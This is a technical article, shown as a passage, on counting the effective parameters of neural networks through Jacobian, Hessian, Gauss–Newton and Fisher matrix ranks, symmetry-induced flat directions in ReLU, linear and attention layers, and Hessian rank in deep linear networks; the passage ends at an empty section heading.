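# Counting the effective parameters of neural networks with flat loss directions

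## What is an effective parameter, and why is counting weights not enough?

A neural network is a function with adjustable weights, which multiply signals as they pass from layer to layer, and biases, which shift them. Training adjusts the weights and biases together until the network's outputs fit some data. The number of weights and biases, called the parameter count p, is the usual measure of a network's size. It is a poor guide to how many ways the network's behaviour can vary, because different settings of the weights often compute exactly the same function, and many more compute nearly the same one. An effective parameter count includes only the independent directions in weight space that make a difference. "Make a difference" can mean several things, so there are several such counts, which can differ for the same network.

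The smallest useful example is f(x) = abx, a linear network with one input, one hidden unit, one output and two weights, a and b. The function is always a straight line through the origin, and only its slope ab can vary. The settings (2, 3), (1, 6) and (−4, −1.5) all give slope 6. Multiplying a by any nonzero number c and dividing b by c leaves the function unchanged. Such a transformation is a parameter symmetry, and the settings these transformations reach from a given starting point form an orbit. For the three settings above, the orbit is the hyperbola ab = 6. The network has p = 2 weights, but the sensible count of effective parameters is 1.

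*A Teacher-Student Perspective on the Dynamics of Learning Near the Optimal Point* (Couto, Mourão and colleagues, 2025) studies the same model with Nᵢ inputs and Nₕ hidden units. The model has (Nᵢ + 1)Nₕ weights but only Nᵢ slopes, so ten inputs and fifty hidden units give 550 weights and 10 slopes. *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models* (Maddox, Benton and Wilson, 2020) mentions an even simpler case, a model that predicts with the sum of its parameters. Adding more parameters to that sum does not make the model more flexible.

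### Getting the count from derivatives

The effective parameters of a real network can't be counted by inspecting its formula, so the count has to be calculated from the Jacobian. This is the matrix of first derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, with a row for each output on each input. For the model abx, the row for input x is (bx, ax), which is a multiple of (b, a). The rank of a matrix is the number of its linearly independent rows, so the rank here is 1, provided that some input is nonzero and that a and b are not both zero. The directions that a matrix sends to zero form its kernel. For abx, the kernel is the line through (a, −b), which is the direction in which the weights (ca, b/c) start to move as c grows from 1. The rank and the kernel dimension always add up to the number of parameters p, which here is 1 + 1 = 2.

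At a = b = 0 the Jacobian is all zeros, so its rank is 0. Changing the weights can still change the slope (setting both to 0.1 gives a slope of 0.01), but the change is second-order, so first derivatives don't capture it.

The loss is a single number for how badly the outputs miss the labels, and the Hessian is the matrix of its second derivatives with respect to pairs of parameters. An eigenvector of the Hessian is a direction that the matrix only scales, and the scaling factor, its eigenvalue, equals the curvature of the loss along that direction. A zero eigenvalue means no curvature, and the rank of the Hessian is the number of nonzero eigenvalues. At a minimum of the loss, no eigenvalue is negative. Muta and Imaizumi (2026), in *Singularity-Induced Local Complexity for High-Dimensional Learning Models*, give the usual reason for treating the rank at a minimum as an effective dimension: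 it is the number of directions along which the loss can change substantially nearby.

### The two parts of the Hessian

How the Hessian relates to the Jacobian takes two lines of calculus. Write θ for all the parameters together and take squared error, L(θ) = ½ Σ rₙ², where rₙ = f(xₙ, θ) − yₙ is the prediction error, or residual, on example n. One differentiation gives Σ rₙ ∇f(xₙ). Both factors depend on θ, so the product rule makes two terms out of the next one:

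H = Σ ∇f(xₙ) ∇f(xₙ)ᵀ + Σ rₙ ∇²f(xₙ)

The first sum is JᵀJ, where J is the Jacobian, and is called the Gauss–Newton matrix. The second sum contains the network's second derivatives, each weighted by a prediction error. Singh, Bachmann and Hofmann (2021), in *Analytic Insights into Structure and Rank of Neural Network Hessian Maps*, call the two parts the outer-product Hessian and the functional Hessian.

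JᵀJ has the same rank as J, because if JᵀJv = 0, then the squared length of Jv, which is vᵀJᵀJv, is also zero. For squared error, the rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix is therefore the number of independent weight directions that change the network's outputs on the dataset to first order, whatever the labels are. Other losses insert the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs between Jᵀ and J, which can lower the rank a little. For example, softmax cross-entropy, the standard classification loss, turns a network's scores into probabilities that stay the same when a constant is added to every score. A weight direction that only shifts the scores in this way changes the outputs but has no Gauss–Newton curvature.

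The error-weighted term vanishes when the network fits every example exactly. Couto and colleagues get an exact fit by training a "student" network to copy a "teacher" of the same shape and examining the point where their weights coincide. With noisy labels the individual errors never vanish, but at the true function they average to zero for each input, so the term drops out of the expected loss. With cross-entropy and definite labels the errors shrink but don't reach zero at any finite weights. The Gauss–Newton matrix then only approximates the full Hessian, and *Limitations of the Empirical Fisher Approximation for Natural Gradient Descent* (Kunstner, Balles and Hennig, 2019) bounds the difference in terms of the total size of the errors.

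For the model abx, suppose the true slope is 6 and the inputs have mean square 1, so the average loss is ½(ab − 6)². The Gauss–Newton matrix has diagonal entries b² and a² and off-diagonal entries ab. The second term of the Hessian adds ab − 6 to each off-diagonal entry.

| Weights (a, b) | Slope | Gauss–Newton eigenvalues | Hessian eigenvalues |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 3) | 6 | 13, 0 | 13, 0 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 2, 0 | 5, −3 |
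| (0, 0) | 0 | 0, 0 | 6, −6 |

At (2, 3) the fit is exact and both matrices have rank 1. The value 13 means little, since it becomes 37 at (1, 6), which gives the same function. At (1, 1) the Hessian has rank 2, although the model still has only one slope. At the origin the Hessian has rank 2 and the other matrix has rank 0, and neither matches that single slope. The Hessian's rank reliably counts the ways the function can change only where the fit is exact and the first derivatives have not lost rank. If the true slope were 0, the origin would be an exact fit, but the Hessian's rank there would be 0.

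A third matrix, the Fisher information matrix from statistics, measures how fast the network's output, treated as a probability distribution over labels, changes with each parameter. To compute it, one takes the gradient of the log-probability of a label, multiplies it by its own transpose, and averages over the inputs and over labels drawn from the network's own predictions. *Low Rank Based Subspace Inference for the Laplace Approximation* (2025) shows that the Fisher and Gauss–Newton matrices are equal, up to scale, when the second derivative of the loss with respect to the outputs does not depend on the label. Squared error and softmax cross-entropy both meet this condition. So at an exact fit with squared error, the Hessian, the Gauss–Newton matrix and the Fisher matrix all have the same rank.

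Kunstner and colleagues warn about the "empirical Fisher", which differs from the Fisher information matrix by using the training labels instead of labels drawn from the model. For squared error, it is proportional to Σ rₙ² ∇f(xₙ) ∇f(xₙ)ᵀ. When the network fits the training data exactly, the residuals rₙ are all zero, so the matrix is zero and gives an effective parameter count of zero.

### Why anyone wants the number

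The oldest use of a parameter count is choosing between models. A bigger model nearly always fits its training data better, so statisticians add a penalty for size. *Estimating the Dimension of a Model* (Schwarz, 1978) introduced the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which adds (p/2) log n to the negative log-likelihood of the best fit, where p is the number of parameters and n is the number of examples. Lower is better. For a network with a million weights trained on 60,000 images in ten classes, the penalty is about 5.5 million. Guessing uniformly among the classes has no penalty and a negative log-likelihood of about 138,000, so even a network that classified every image perfectly would have a BIC about forty times higher than guessing.

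In *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020) accept that BIC would almost never select a deep network, and trace this to a mistake in BIC's derivation. The derivation approximates the likelihood around the best weights by a Gaussian bell, which narrows in every direction as data accumulate, and each narrowing direction adds ½ log n to the penalty. But the actual likelihood does not narrow along an orbit. In the simplest case, the loss near a best setting is a sum of d′ squares, with d′ smaller than p, and Murfet and colleagues say that there are d′ effective parameters near that setting. One example is the model abx with a nonzero true slope, for which the correct penalty is ½ log n, while BIC's formula gives log n.

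Watanabe (2012), in *A Widely Applicable Bayesian Information Criterion*, calls a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher matrix is everywhere positive definite, and singular otherwise. The model abx fails both tests. Drton and Plummer (2013), in *A Bayesian information criterion for singular models*, identify the same problem in older statistical models such as factor analysis and mixtures, so it is not unique to neural networks. Watanabe's criterion replaces p/2 with the learning coefficient, an exponent that describes how the volume of near-optimal weights shrinks.

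The way parameters are counted also matters to the debate over generalization, meaning how well a trained model does on data it has not seen. Textbook statistics predicts that test error will fall and then rise as a model gains parameters. In large networks, test error plotted against the parameter count p often falls, rises and falls again, a pattern known as double descent that appears to contradict the textbook. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the apparent contradiction depends on using p to measure model size. In a well-known experiment with decision trees, p first grows because a single tree gets more leaves. Once that tree is full, p grows because the experimenters average over more trees, and the second descent begins exactly at the switch. The evidence in the paper comes from trees, boosting and linear regression, so it does not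 settle the matter for neural networks. Maddox and colleagues make the related point that in a linear model, n data points can determine at most n parameters, however many the model has.

The count also matters for optimization. Newton's method multiplies the gradient by the inverse of the Hessian, and natural gradient descent multiplies it by the inverse of the Fisher matrix. A matrix with a zero eigenvalue has no inverse. An eigenvalue of 10⁻⁶ causes nearly as much trouble, because inverting it multiplies any noise along that direction by a million. Flat directions affect plain gradient descent too. Couto and colleagues calculate that, near an optimum, a displacement along a direction with curvature h decays like e^(−ht), so along a flat direction it does not decay.

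### Four choices behind every count

Two people can compute different numbers for the same network without either making a mistake, because the question leaves four things open.

Anyone counting effective parameters has to choose where in weight space to count, because the result can vary. For the model abx, with weights a and b, the rank of the Jacobian is 1 everywhere except the origin. The variation matters more in networks with ReLU activations, which pass positive signals through and replace negative ones with zero. *Functional Dimension of Feedforward ReLU Neural Networks* (Grigsby, Lindsey and colleagues, 2022) defines the count at a single weight setting because the amount of redundancy differs between regions. A single number for the whole architecture, such as the maximum over all settings, is easier to quote but may not describe a particular trained network.

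The Jacobian's rank also depends on the inputs. A line with an intercept, f(x) = wx + v, has two real parameters, but on a single data point its Jacobian has one row and therefore rank 1. Matveev, Esser and colleagues (2026) state in *Functional Degeneracy in Neural Networks* that the rank can exceed neither the number of parameters, p, nor the number of inputs times the number of outputs. A classifier with a million weights and ten outputs, examined on 1,000 images, can therefore show a rank of at most 10,000, so its Gauss–Newton matrix has at least 990,000 zero eigenvalues regardless of how the network was built. That rank is the right number for studying how the network trains on those 1,000 images, but it is far too low for studying what the network could do on any image.

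A third difficulty is that a computer with finite precision can return 10⁻⁹ for an eigenvalue that is exactly 0. Matveev and colleagues therefore treat directions whose eigenvalues are below 10⁻⁶ times the largest as part of the kernel. A direction can also have real curvature that is too small to matter. If the eigenvalues are 100, 1 and 0.01, the exact rank is 3, but a cutoff at 0.1 gives 2. Maddox and colleagues use a soft count, which adds up h/(h + z) over the eigenvalues h for a chosen scale z. With z = 1, the soft count in this example is 1.5. Matveev and colleagues note that rescaling a ReLU unit's weights without changing the function preserves the rank of the Gauss–Newton matrix but generally changes its eigenvalues, so a thresholded count can differ between two sets of weights that compute the same function.

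Finally, one can count directions that change the function or directions that change the loss. The loss depends on the labels, and unless the network fits them exactly, the Hessian of the loss includes the error-weighted term that produced the spurious second direction at (1, 1). Matveev and colleagues remove this term by replacing the labels with the trained network's own outputs. Every residual is then zero, so the Hessian of the new loss is exactly the Gauss–Newton matrix, even if the network learned its task poorly.

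The main families of counts settle these choices differently:

- The rank of the Hessian is the number of directions in which the loss has curvature at one weight setting, usually a minimum.
- Functional dimension is the largest rank that the Jacobian can reach at one weight setting over all finite sets of inputs.
- The dimension of the quotient space is what remains after every orbit of the known symmetries shrinks to a single point.
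- Spectral effective dimension, the soft count, gives each eigenvalue of the Hessian or Fisher matrix a weight between 0 and 1 according to its size.
- Degrees of freedom, the statistician's count, measure how strongly a model's fitted values respond to changes in the training labels.
- The learning coefficient, which Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, adapt to a single trained network, is the exponent with which the volume of nearby low-loss weights shrinks as the tolerated excess loss goes to zero.

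## Why does a continuous symmetry create zero eigenvalues, and how many?

The model f(x) = abx fits exactly at weights (2, 3). There, the Hessian's zero eigenvalue has eigenvector (2, −3), which is also the direction in which the rescaling symmetry moves the weights. Every continuous symmetry, meaning one that can move the weights by arbitrarily small amounts, produces a zero eigenvalue at a minimum in the same way. We can prove this by differentiating twice.

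Write φ(α, θ) for the weights that a symmetry produces when it acts on θ by an amount α, with φ(0, θ) = θ. For abx, one can take φ = (e^α a, e^(−α) b). The symmetry leaves the loss unchanged, so L(φ(α, θ)) = L(θ) for every α. Differentiating with respect to α and then setting α = 0 gives

φ′ · ∇L = 0

Here φ′ is the derivative of φ at α = 0, which is the symmetry direction. For abx it is (a, −b). The gradient is therefore perpendicular to the symmetry direction at every weight setting, and because the equation holds everywhere, one can differentiate it again, this time with respect to θ. The product rule gives two terms:

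Hφ′ + [∂φ′]∇L = 0

The bracket is the transposed matrix of derivatives of φ′ with respect to the weights. *Neural Mechanics* (Kunin, Sagastuy-Brena and colleagues, 2020) derives this identity for the common symmetries of neural networks, and *Explaining Near-Zero Hessian Eigenvalues Through Approximate Symmetries in Neural Networks* (Kühn and Rosenow, 2026) uses it in this general form. At a critical point, where the gradient is zero, the second term vanishes and Hφ′ = 0, so φ′ is an eigenvector of the Hessian with eigenvalue zero.

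This requires φ′ to be nonzero. At a = b = 0, the gradient of the abx loss is zero, but φ′ = (a, −b) is also zero because rescaling leaves that point unchanged. The identity therefore does not guarantee a zero eigenvalue, and the Hessian has none there.

### Why the Hessian can curve along a symmetry direction

Away from critical points, the second term remains, so the loss can have curvature along φ′ even though it is constant along the orbit. Kühn and Rosenow explain this with the function L(x, y) = (x² + y² − 1)², which depends only on the distance from the origin, so rotations leave it unchanged. Its minima form the unit circle.

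At the minimum (1, 0), the symmetry direction points along y. A step of size ε in that direction gives L = ε⁴, which has no ε² term, so the curvature is zero. At (2, 0) the symmetry direction also points along y, but the curvature along it is 12. The orbit is a circle, so a straight step along its tangent ends slightly outside it, by an amount proportional to ε². The loss at (2, 0) increases outward, so the step raises the loss in proportion to ε², which gives positive curvature. Inside the unit circle the loss decreases outward, so the curvature in the symmetry direction is negative (−3 at (0.5, 0)).

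The abx model behaves the same way. At weights (1, 1), the Hessian has an eigenvalue of 5, and its eigenvector (1, −1) is the symmetry direction. The curvature of 5 therefore comes entirely from the bend of the hyperbola ab = 1.

This matters in practice because many networks never reach a critical point of the plain loss. Weight decay, a common technique, adds a penalty of γ/2 times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. Where training settles, the gradient of the plain loss is then −γθ. Substituting this into the identity for a rescaling symmetry gives Hφ′ = γφ′, so φ′ is an eigenvector of the plain Hessian with eigenvalue exactly γ. If γ = 0.0001, counting only exact zeros would miss every rescaling direction, but counting with a threshold of 0.001 would include them.

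### Symmetries of the function

The derivation so far used only the invariance of the loss. The symmetries of a network's architecture are stronger, since they leave the output unchanged on every input: f(φ(α, θ), x) = f(θ, x). Differentiating with respect to α gives Jφ′ = 0, where J is the Jacobian of the output with respect to the weights. The Gauss–Newton matrix has J as its last factor, so it also sends φ′ to zero. This argument doesn't involve the loss gradient, so it holds at every weight setting, trained or not. For the model abx at (a, b) = (1, 1), the Gauss–Newton matrix has a zero eigenvalue with eigenvector (1, −1).

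Some symmetries of a loss change the function the network computes. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) gives the example of a linear network whose loss depends only on inner products between its outputs for pairs of inputs. Rotating all the outputs together preserves the loss but changes the function, so the Jacobian need not vanish along that direction.

The Gauss–Newton matrix (or the Fisher matrix, where the two agree) is therefore the safer choice for counting architectural symmetries away from a critical point.

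### How many directions each component contributes

Each linearly independent symmetry direction adds one dimension to the kernel. The table gives the number of these directions for common components, at weights with no special coincidences such as a unit whose weights are all zero. Transformers, the architecture behind current language models, use attention heads to combine information from different positions in a text.

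| Component | Change that preserves the function | Independent directions |
|---|---|---|
| M hidden ReLU units | Scale a unit's incoming weights and bias by c > 0, and its outgoing weights by 1/c | M |
| M hidden tanh units | Flip the signs of a unit's incoming and outgoing weights | 0 |
| Two linear layers joined by M hidden units | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse between the layers | M² if M is at most the input and output widths |
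| Softmax output layer with n inputs | Add the same vector to the weights of every class | n, plus 1 with a bias |
| Attention head with key size d_k and value size d_v | Insert an invertible matrix and its inverse in two places | d_k² + d_v² |
| The same head with rotary position encoding | As above, with far fewer matrices allowed in one of the two places | d_k + d_v² |
| Any set of interchangeable units or heads | Swap them | 0 |

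For ReLU units, the symmetry is the rescaling of abx, applied to each unit separately. A bias adds no new direction, because it must scale with the incoming weights. Zhao and colleagues point out that ReLU networks can also have hidden symmetries, which depend on the particular weights, so M is a minimum.

The linear case has many more directions. Two linear layers compute W₂W₁x, and (W₂S⁻¹)(SW₁) is the same product for any invertible M × M matrix S. Setting S = e^(αA) gives a continuous symmetry with direction (AW₁, −W₂A). A can be any M × M matrix, so there are M² linearly independent choices. A ReLU between the layers reduces this to M, because the only matrices near the identity that commute with a ReLU for every input are diagonal with positive entries.

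The M² choices of A sometimes give fewer than M² independent flat directions, and sometimes there are flat directions that no A produces. Kühn and Rosenow calculate the corrections for N inputs, M hidden units and C outputs, assuming full-rank weight matrices.

If the hidden layer is wider than both the input and the output, some choices of A leave the weights unchanged. They act only on hidden dimensions that no input reaches, and their output lies only in hidden dimensions that W₂ maps to zero. There are (M − N)(M − C) independent choices of this kind, so we subtract them from the count.

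If the hidden width lies between the output and input widths, with C < M < N, there are extra zero eigenvalues instead. W₂ maps M − C hidden dimensions to zero, so changing W₁ only along those dimensions leaves the output unchanged. This gives N(M − C) independent changes. The matrices A already account for M(M − C) of them, so (N − M)(M − C) are new. The same happens with input and output exchanged.

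With five inputs and two outputs, the three cases look like this:

| Hidden width M | Weights | Zero directions | Directions left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 1² = 1 | 6 |
| 3 | 21 | 3² + 2 × 1 = 11 | 10 |
| 6 | 42 | 6² − 1 × 4 = 32 | 10 |

The last two networks can produce any 2 × 5 matrix, which has 10 entries. With one hidden unit, the product has rank at most 1, so subtracting 10 from the 7 weights would give a meaningless count of −3 zeros. Biases add M more zeros in the linear case, because the output bias can undo any shift of the hidden biases.

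The softmax shift is a symmetry of the last layer. Adding the same vector g to the weights of every class changes every score by the same amount, g · x, which leaves the softmax output unchanged. The loss is therefore flat along n directions, one for each entry of g, regardless of the number of classes.

Kühn and Rosenow trained a network on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes. The network has 3,072 inputs, two hidden layers of 128 ReLU units, ten outputs and no biases, for a total of 410,880 weights. Rescaling contributes 256 directions and the softmax shift 128, which together are less than 0.1% of the weights. Without the ReLUs, 383,232 directions, or 93%, would leave the function unchanged. Exact symmetry therefore accounts for very little of the redundancy in an ordinary ReLU network, although the symmetries that the ReLUs break may still produce small eigenvalues.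 Arjevani (2026) argues in *Eigenvalues of the Hessian in Deep Learning* that symmetries of the weights do not explain the whole cluster of near-zero eigenvalues.

### An attention layer, worked through

A transformer represents each token (a word or piece of a word) as a vector, here of width 768. An attention head multiplies the vector by one matrix, W_Q, to get a query and by another, W_K, to get a key. The score between tokens i and j is the inner product of i's query with j's key:

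(W_Q xᵢ) · (W_K xⱼ) = xᵢᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K xⱼ

A softmax turns each token's scores into weights that sum to 1. The head then uses those weights to average the tokens' value vectors, W_V xⱼ, and an output matrix W_O maps the result back to width 768.

An attention head's output depends on the query and key matrices only through the product W_QᵀW_K, and on the value and output matrices only through W_O W_V. Each product therefore has the same symmetry as two adjacent linear layers. With keys of size d_k and values of size d_v, a head has d_k² + d_v² symmetry directions.

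Each attention layer in the smallest GPT-2 model has 12 heads of size 64. Each head has 64² + 64² = 8,192 directions that leave the layer's output unchanged, so the layer has 98,304. The layer's four matrices hold 4 × 768² = 2,359,296 weights, so these directions are about 4% of the dimensions of its weight space.

Morrow (2026), in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism*, shows that this share is 1/(2H) for H heads when the head size is the width divided by H. Splitting the layer into more heads makes each inserted matrix smaller without changing the number of weights. A single head of size 768 wastes half of its weights, while 12 heads waste 1/24.

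The standard layer has 4,096 such directions per head. *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction* (2026) allows only rotations between queries and keys, which would give 64 × 63/2 = 2,016. That count is too small for the standard layer because doubling every query and halving every key also leaves the scores unchanged, and this is not a rotation.

*Functional Equivalence in Attention* (Tran, Bui and colleagues, 2026) shows that the larger count is also complete if every matrix has full rank and no two heads share the same query–key product. Random weights meet these conditions with probability 1. Two layers that meet them and compute the same function can differ only by these inserted matrices and the order of the heads. The theorem covers a single attention layer, and a whole transformer can have further symmetries that involve several layers at once.

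Biases hardly change the share of redundant directions. A key bias adds the same amount to all of a token's scores, and the softmax cancels it. A value bias passes through the averaging unchanged because the weights sum to 1, so it only duplicates the output bias. Query biases do have an effect. In the example, the layer gains 3,072 bias parameters, of which 768 key biases and 768 value biases are redundant. This brings the total to 99,840 redundant directions out of 2,362,368 parameters, still about 4%. Morrow checked the claim about keys by training a small language model on Shakespeare's text. The gradients of the key biases were zero to numerical precision throughout, while those of the query biases were small but apparently not zero.

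**Rotary position encoding**, which many recent language models use, makes a larger difference. It splits the coordinates of each query and key into pairs and rotates every pair by an angle proportional to the token's position, so that scores depend on how far apart two tokens are. This puts a rotation between W_Qᵀ and W_K, so an inserted matrix cancels only if it commutes with the rotations for all distances. Within each pair, such a matrix must be a rotation combined with a scaling, which has two free numbers. With d_k/2 pairs, the number of query–key directions falls from d_k² to d_k. Morrow sketches this argument, and Tran and colleagues prove that no other directions remain.

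The rotations do not affect the values, so a head of size 64 keeps 64 + 4,096 = 4,160 flat directions. The layer has 49,920 of them, equal to about 2% of its weight count. Key biases also stop being redundant, because the amount a key bias adds to a score now depends on the distance between the tokens. The older sinusoidal encoding, which adds a position vector to each token before the layer, changes none of these counts.

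In many models, several heads also share one set of keys and values. The heads in a group must then use the same inserted matrix, so we count one matrix per group instead of one per head. In Morrow's example, Llama-2-70B, 64 heads of size 128 form 8 groups. Sharing alone cuts the query–key directions in a layer from 1,048,576 to 131,072, and rotary encoding cuts them further, to 1,024.

### Why permutations add nothing

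Swapping two hidden units, or two whole heads, preserves the function exactly but contributes no zero eigenvalue, because a swap is discrete. It has no continuous amount α to differentiate with respect to, so it gives no direction φ′. The 128! orderings of a layer of 128 units are separate points in weight space that represent the same solution, and the Hessian has the same eigenvalues at each of them. The sign flips of tanh units are also discrete and contribute no zero eigenvalues.

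Discrete symmetries constrain the Hessian at the points they leave fixed, such as a setting where two units have identical weights. Yang and Ziyin (2025) show in *An Equivariance Toolbox for Learning Dynamics* that when the symmetry swaps two units, exchanging the matching rows and columns must leave the Hessian at such a point unchanged. This forces some entries to be equal but does not force any eigenvalue to be zero.

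## What is the rank of the Hessian in a deep linear network?

A linear network multiplies its input by one weight matrix after another, with no ReLU or other nonlinearity in between:

F(x) = W_L ⋯ W₂W₁x

A deep linear network computes the same function as a single matrix, so it has little practical use, but the rank of its Hessian can be worked out exactly. In a ReLU network, each input activates its own set of units, so the rank can depend on the details of the dataset. In a linear network with squared error, the data enter the Hessian only through two matrices, the average of xxᵀ over the inputs x and the average of the prediction error times xᵀ, which we call Ω. Singh and colleagues used this to work out the rank from the widths of the layers.

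In their formulas, the network has L weight matrices and layer widths M₀, M₁, …, M_L, where M₀ = d is the number of inputs and M_L = K is the number of outputs. M is the total number of hidden units. The inputs span r independent directions, so r = d unless some inputs are redundant, and q is the smallest of r, K and the hidden widths. The formulas assume that every weight matrix has the largest rank its shape allows, which is true of random initial weights with probability 1.

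### Compressing every weight change into one matrix

Suppose each matrix W_l changes by a small amount ΔW_l. To first order, the end-to-end matrix W_L ⋯ W₁ changes by

Δ̄ = Σ (W_L ⋯ W_{l+1}) ΔW_l (W_{l−1} ⋯ W₁)

where the sum runs over the layers. Δ̄ has only K × d entries, however many weights the network has. The outputs respond to a weight change only through Δ̄, and so does the Gauss–Newton matrix. Its rank is therefore the number of independent matrices Δ̄ that the weights can produce, after dropping any input directions that never occur in the data.

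If no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output, the weights can produce every Δ̄, and the rank is Kr. Now suppose that the narrowest hidden layer has q units, fewer than K and r. Call the product of the matrices before this layer V, which is q × r, and the product of the matrices after it U, which is K × q. Changing any matrix after the narrow layer gives a Δ̄ of the form BV, and the last matrix alone can produce all of these. Changing any matrix before it gives the form UA, and the first matrix alone can produce all of those. So

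Δ̄ = UA + BV

A has qr free entries and B has Kq. Matrices of the form UCV, with q² free entries in C, are counted twice, so we subtract q² once. This leaves q(r + K − q) independent changes. The formula also covers networks without a narrow layer, since setting q = K or q = r gives Kr. For five inputs, two outputs and one hidden layer, it gives 6 with one hidden unit and 10 with three, which agrees with the earlier count by symmetries.

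Singh and colleagues prove the same result with Kronecker products. The Kronecker product A ⊗ B replaces each entry of A with that entry times B, so multiplying ΔW on both sides can be written as a single matrix acting on the flattened ΔW. Stacking one such block per layer gives a tall matrix with the same rank as the Gauss–Newton matrix. Row operations eliminate all but two of the blocks, I ⊗ V and Uᵀ ⊗ I, where each I is an identity matrix of the appropriate size. A known identity gives the rank of this pair as K rank(V) + r rank(U) − rank(U) rank(V), which is again q(r + K − q).

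This number is also the dimension of the set of matrices of rank at most q, a fact that Crăciun and Ghoshdastidar (2024) use in *On the Convergence of Gradient Descent for Large Learning Rates*. A network with a q-unit bottleneck can represent only these end-to-end matrices, so the Gauss–Newton rank is the dimension of the set of functions the network can compute on the data.

### Adding the error-weighted term

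The rest of the Hessian contains the network's second derivatives, weighted by the errors. Each output is linear in any one weight matrix when the others are fixed, so the entries of this term that pair a layer with itself are zero. The entries for two different layers form a Kronecker product that involves Ω.

Singh and colleagues calculate the rank of each layer's group of columns and add the results. Write s for the rank of Ω, and let q here be the smallest of r, K, the hidden widths and s. The first layer contributes q(M₁ + s − q), each middle layer contributes q(M_{l−1} + M_l − q), and the last layer contributes q(M_{L−1} + s − q). The sum is an upper bound because the spans of different layers' columns could overlap. The bound is exact for networks with two weight matrices, and in experiments at initialization it was also exact for deeper networks.

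Adding the ranks of the two parts bounds the rank of the full Hessian. The measured rank was slightly lower and always fitted one formula, which Singh and colleagues report as an empirical fact:

| Quantity | Formula | Status | Widths 2-3-3-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gauss–Newton rank | q(r + K − q) | Proved | 4 |
| Rank of the error-weighted term | at most 2qM + 2qs − Lq² | Proved | at most 20 |
| Hessian rank, upper bound | sum of the two rows above | Proved | at most 24 |
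| Hessian rank | 2qM − Lq² + q(r + K) | Found empirically | 20 |
| Number of zero eigenvalues, if r = d | Σ (Mᵢ − q)(Mᵢ₊₁ − q) | Follows from the empirical formula | 1 |

A network has Σ MᵢMᵢ₊₁ weights, so the number of zero eigenvalues in the last row equals the number of weights left after removing q units from every layer.

### A network with 21 weights

The last column of the table is for a network with two inputs, two hidden layers of three units and two outputs. It has 6 + 9 + 6 = 21 weights, so the rank can't exceed 21 and the proved bound of 24 adds no information. The predicted rank of 20 is small enough to check by hand.

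Let W₁ be the 2 × 2 identity with a row of zeros below it, W₂ the 3 × 3 identity, and W₃ the 2 × 2 identity with a column of zeros on its right. The network then returns its input unchanged. Let the correct output always be zero, and let the inputs be uncorrelated with mean square 1. Expanding the loss to second order gives these 21 eigenvalues:

- 5, three times
- 1, three times
- −1, six times
- 1.62, 0.62, −0.62 and −1.62, twice each
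- 0, once

The zero corresponds to the weight that joins the third unit of one hidden layer to the third unit of the next. The first of these units receives no input and the second does not affect the output, so the weight between them has no effect. Subtracting q = 2 from every width leaves a network with widths 0-1-1-0, whose only weight is this one.

Every other setting of the weights has such a direction too. The two inputs can produce activity in at most two of the first hidden layer's three dimensions, and the two outputs depend on at most two of the second's. Some change to W₂ connects an unused dimension of the first layer to an unused dimension of the second, and it alters neither the output nor the gradient. The rank therefore never exceeds 20. It reaches 20 at one setting, so the determinant of some 20 × 20 block of the Hessian is a polynomial that is not identically zero. Such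 a polynomial is nonzero almost everywhere, so the rank equals 20 for almost all weights and targets.

A similar construction works whenever no hidden layer is narrower than both the input and the output. It gives (Mᵢ − q)(Mᵢ₊₁ − q) flat directions for each weight matrix, so in these networks the rank can't exceed the empirical formula. Proving that the formula is exact also requires showing that there are no other flat directions, and no general proof seems to have appeared since 2021. Later work often needs only the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian. *Depth, Not Data* (2026), for example, starts from the same split and concentrates on that part because the other vanishes as the loss approaches zero.

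The rank of the 21-weight network depends strongly on where one looks:

| Weights | Gauss–Newton rank | Hessian rank |
|---|---|---|
| Random start | 4 | 20 |
| Exact fit, with full-rank matrices | 4 | 4 |
| All weights zero | 0 | 0 |

At an exact fit, only the Gauss–Newton part of the Hessian remains. *The Expected Loss of Preconditioned Langevin Dynamics Reveals the Hessian Rank* (2024) credits Mulayoff and Michaeli (2020) with showing that the rank at a global minimum is the input dimension times the output dimension, whatever the depth. In this network, the rank is 2 × 2 = 4. The other 17 directions all come from symmetries. Each of the two hidden layers contributes 3² = 9, but one combination of these 18 does not change the weights.

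*Towards Scaling Deep Neural Networks with Predictive Coding* (2025) calculates that the whole Hessian is zero at the origin when there is more than one hidden layer, which gives the last row of the table. The loss changes there only at third order or higher. *Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (2025) proves a weaker result, that at every critical point there is some direction along which the loss has no second-order change. This doesn't guarantee a zero eigenvalue, since positive and negative curvature can cancel, as they do along the a axis for the model abx at the origin.

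### Which rank counts effective parameters?

Singh and colleagues describe the Hessian's rank as a measure of the effective number of parameters, and they plot it at initialization as a fraction of the parameter count. For the 21-weight network, the fraction is 20/21, or 95%. But the network can only compute a 2 × 2 matrix, which has four entries. If each hidden layer grows to 100 units, the network has 10,400 weights and the formula gives a rank of 796, although the network can compute the same set of functions as before. The Gauss–Newton rank is 4 in both cases.

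Part of their argument is that the soft count, the sum of h/(h + z) over the eigenvalues, approaches the rank as z shrinks. But the soft count comes from Bayesian statistics, where it relies on approximating the distribution of plausible weights by a Gaussian centered on the best ones. That approximation makes sense at a minimum, but in the worked example ten of the 21 eigenvalues are negative, so the loss decreases in ten directions and no such Gaussian exists.

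The Gauss–Newton rank is therefore the better count of effective parameters, as is the Hessian's rank at an exact fit where the matrices keep their full rank. (If the target has lower rank, the matrices at the minimum may lose rank too, and one needs the learning coefficient.) The Hessian's full rank at initialization is relevant to optimization. After a small step Δθ, the gradient changes by about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, so the rank of H is the number of independent directions in which the gradient can change nearby. In the wide version of the example, the gradient can change in 796 independent directions, even though the function can change in only four.

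### Measuring the rank

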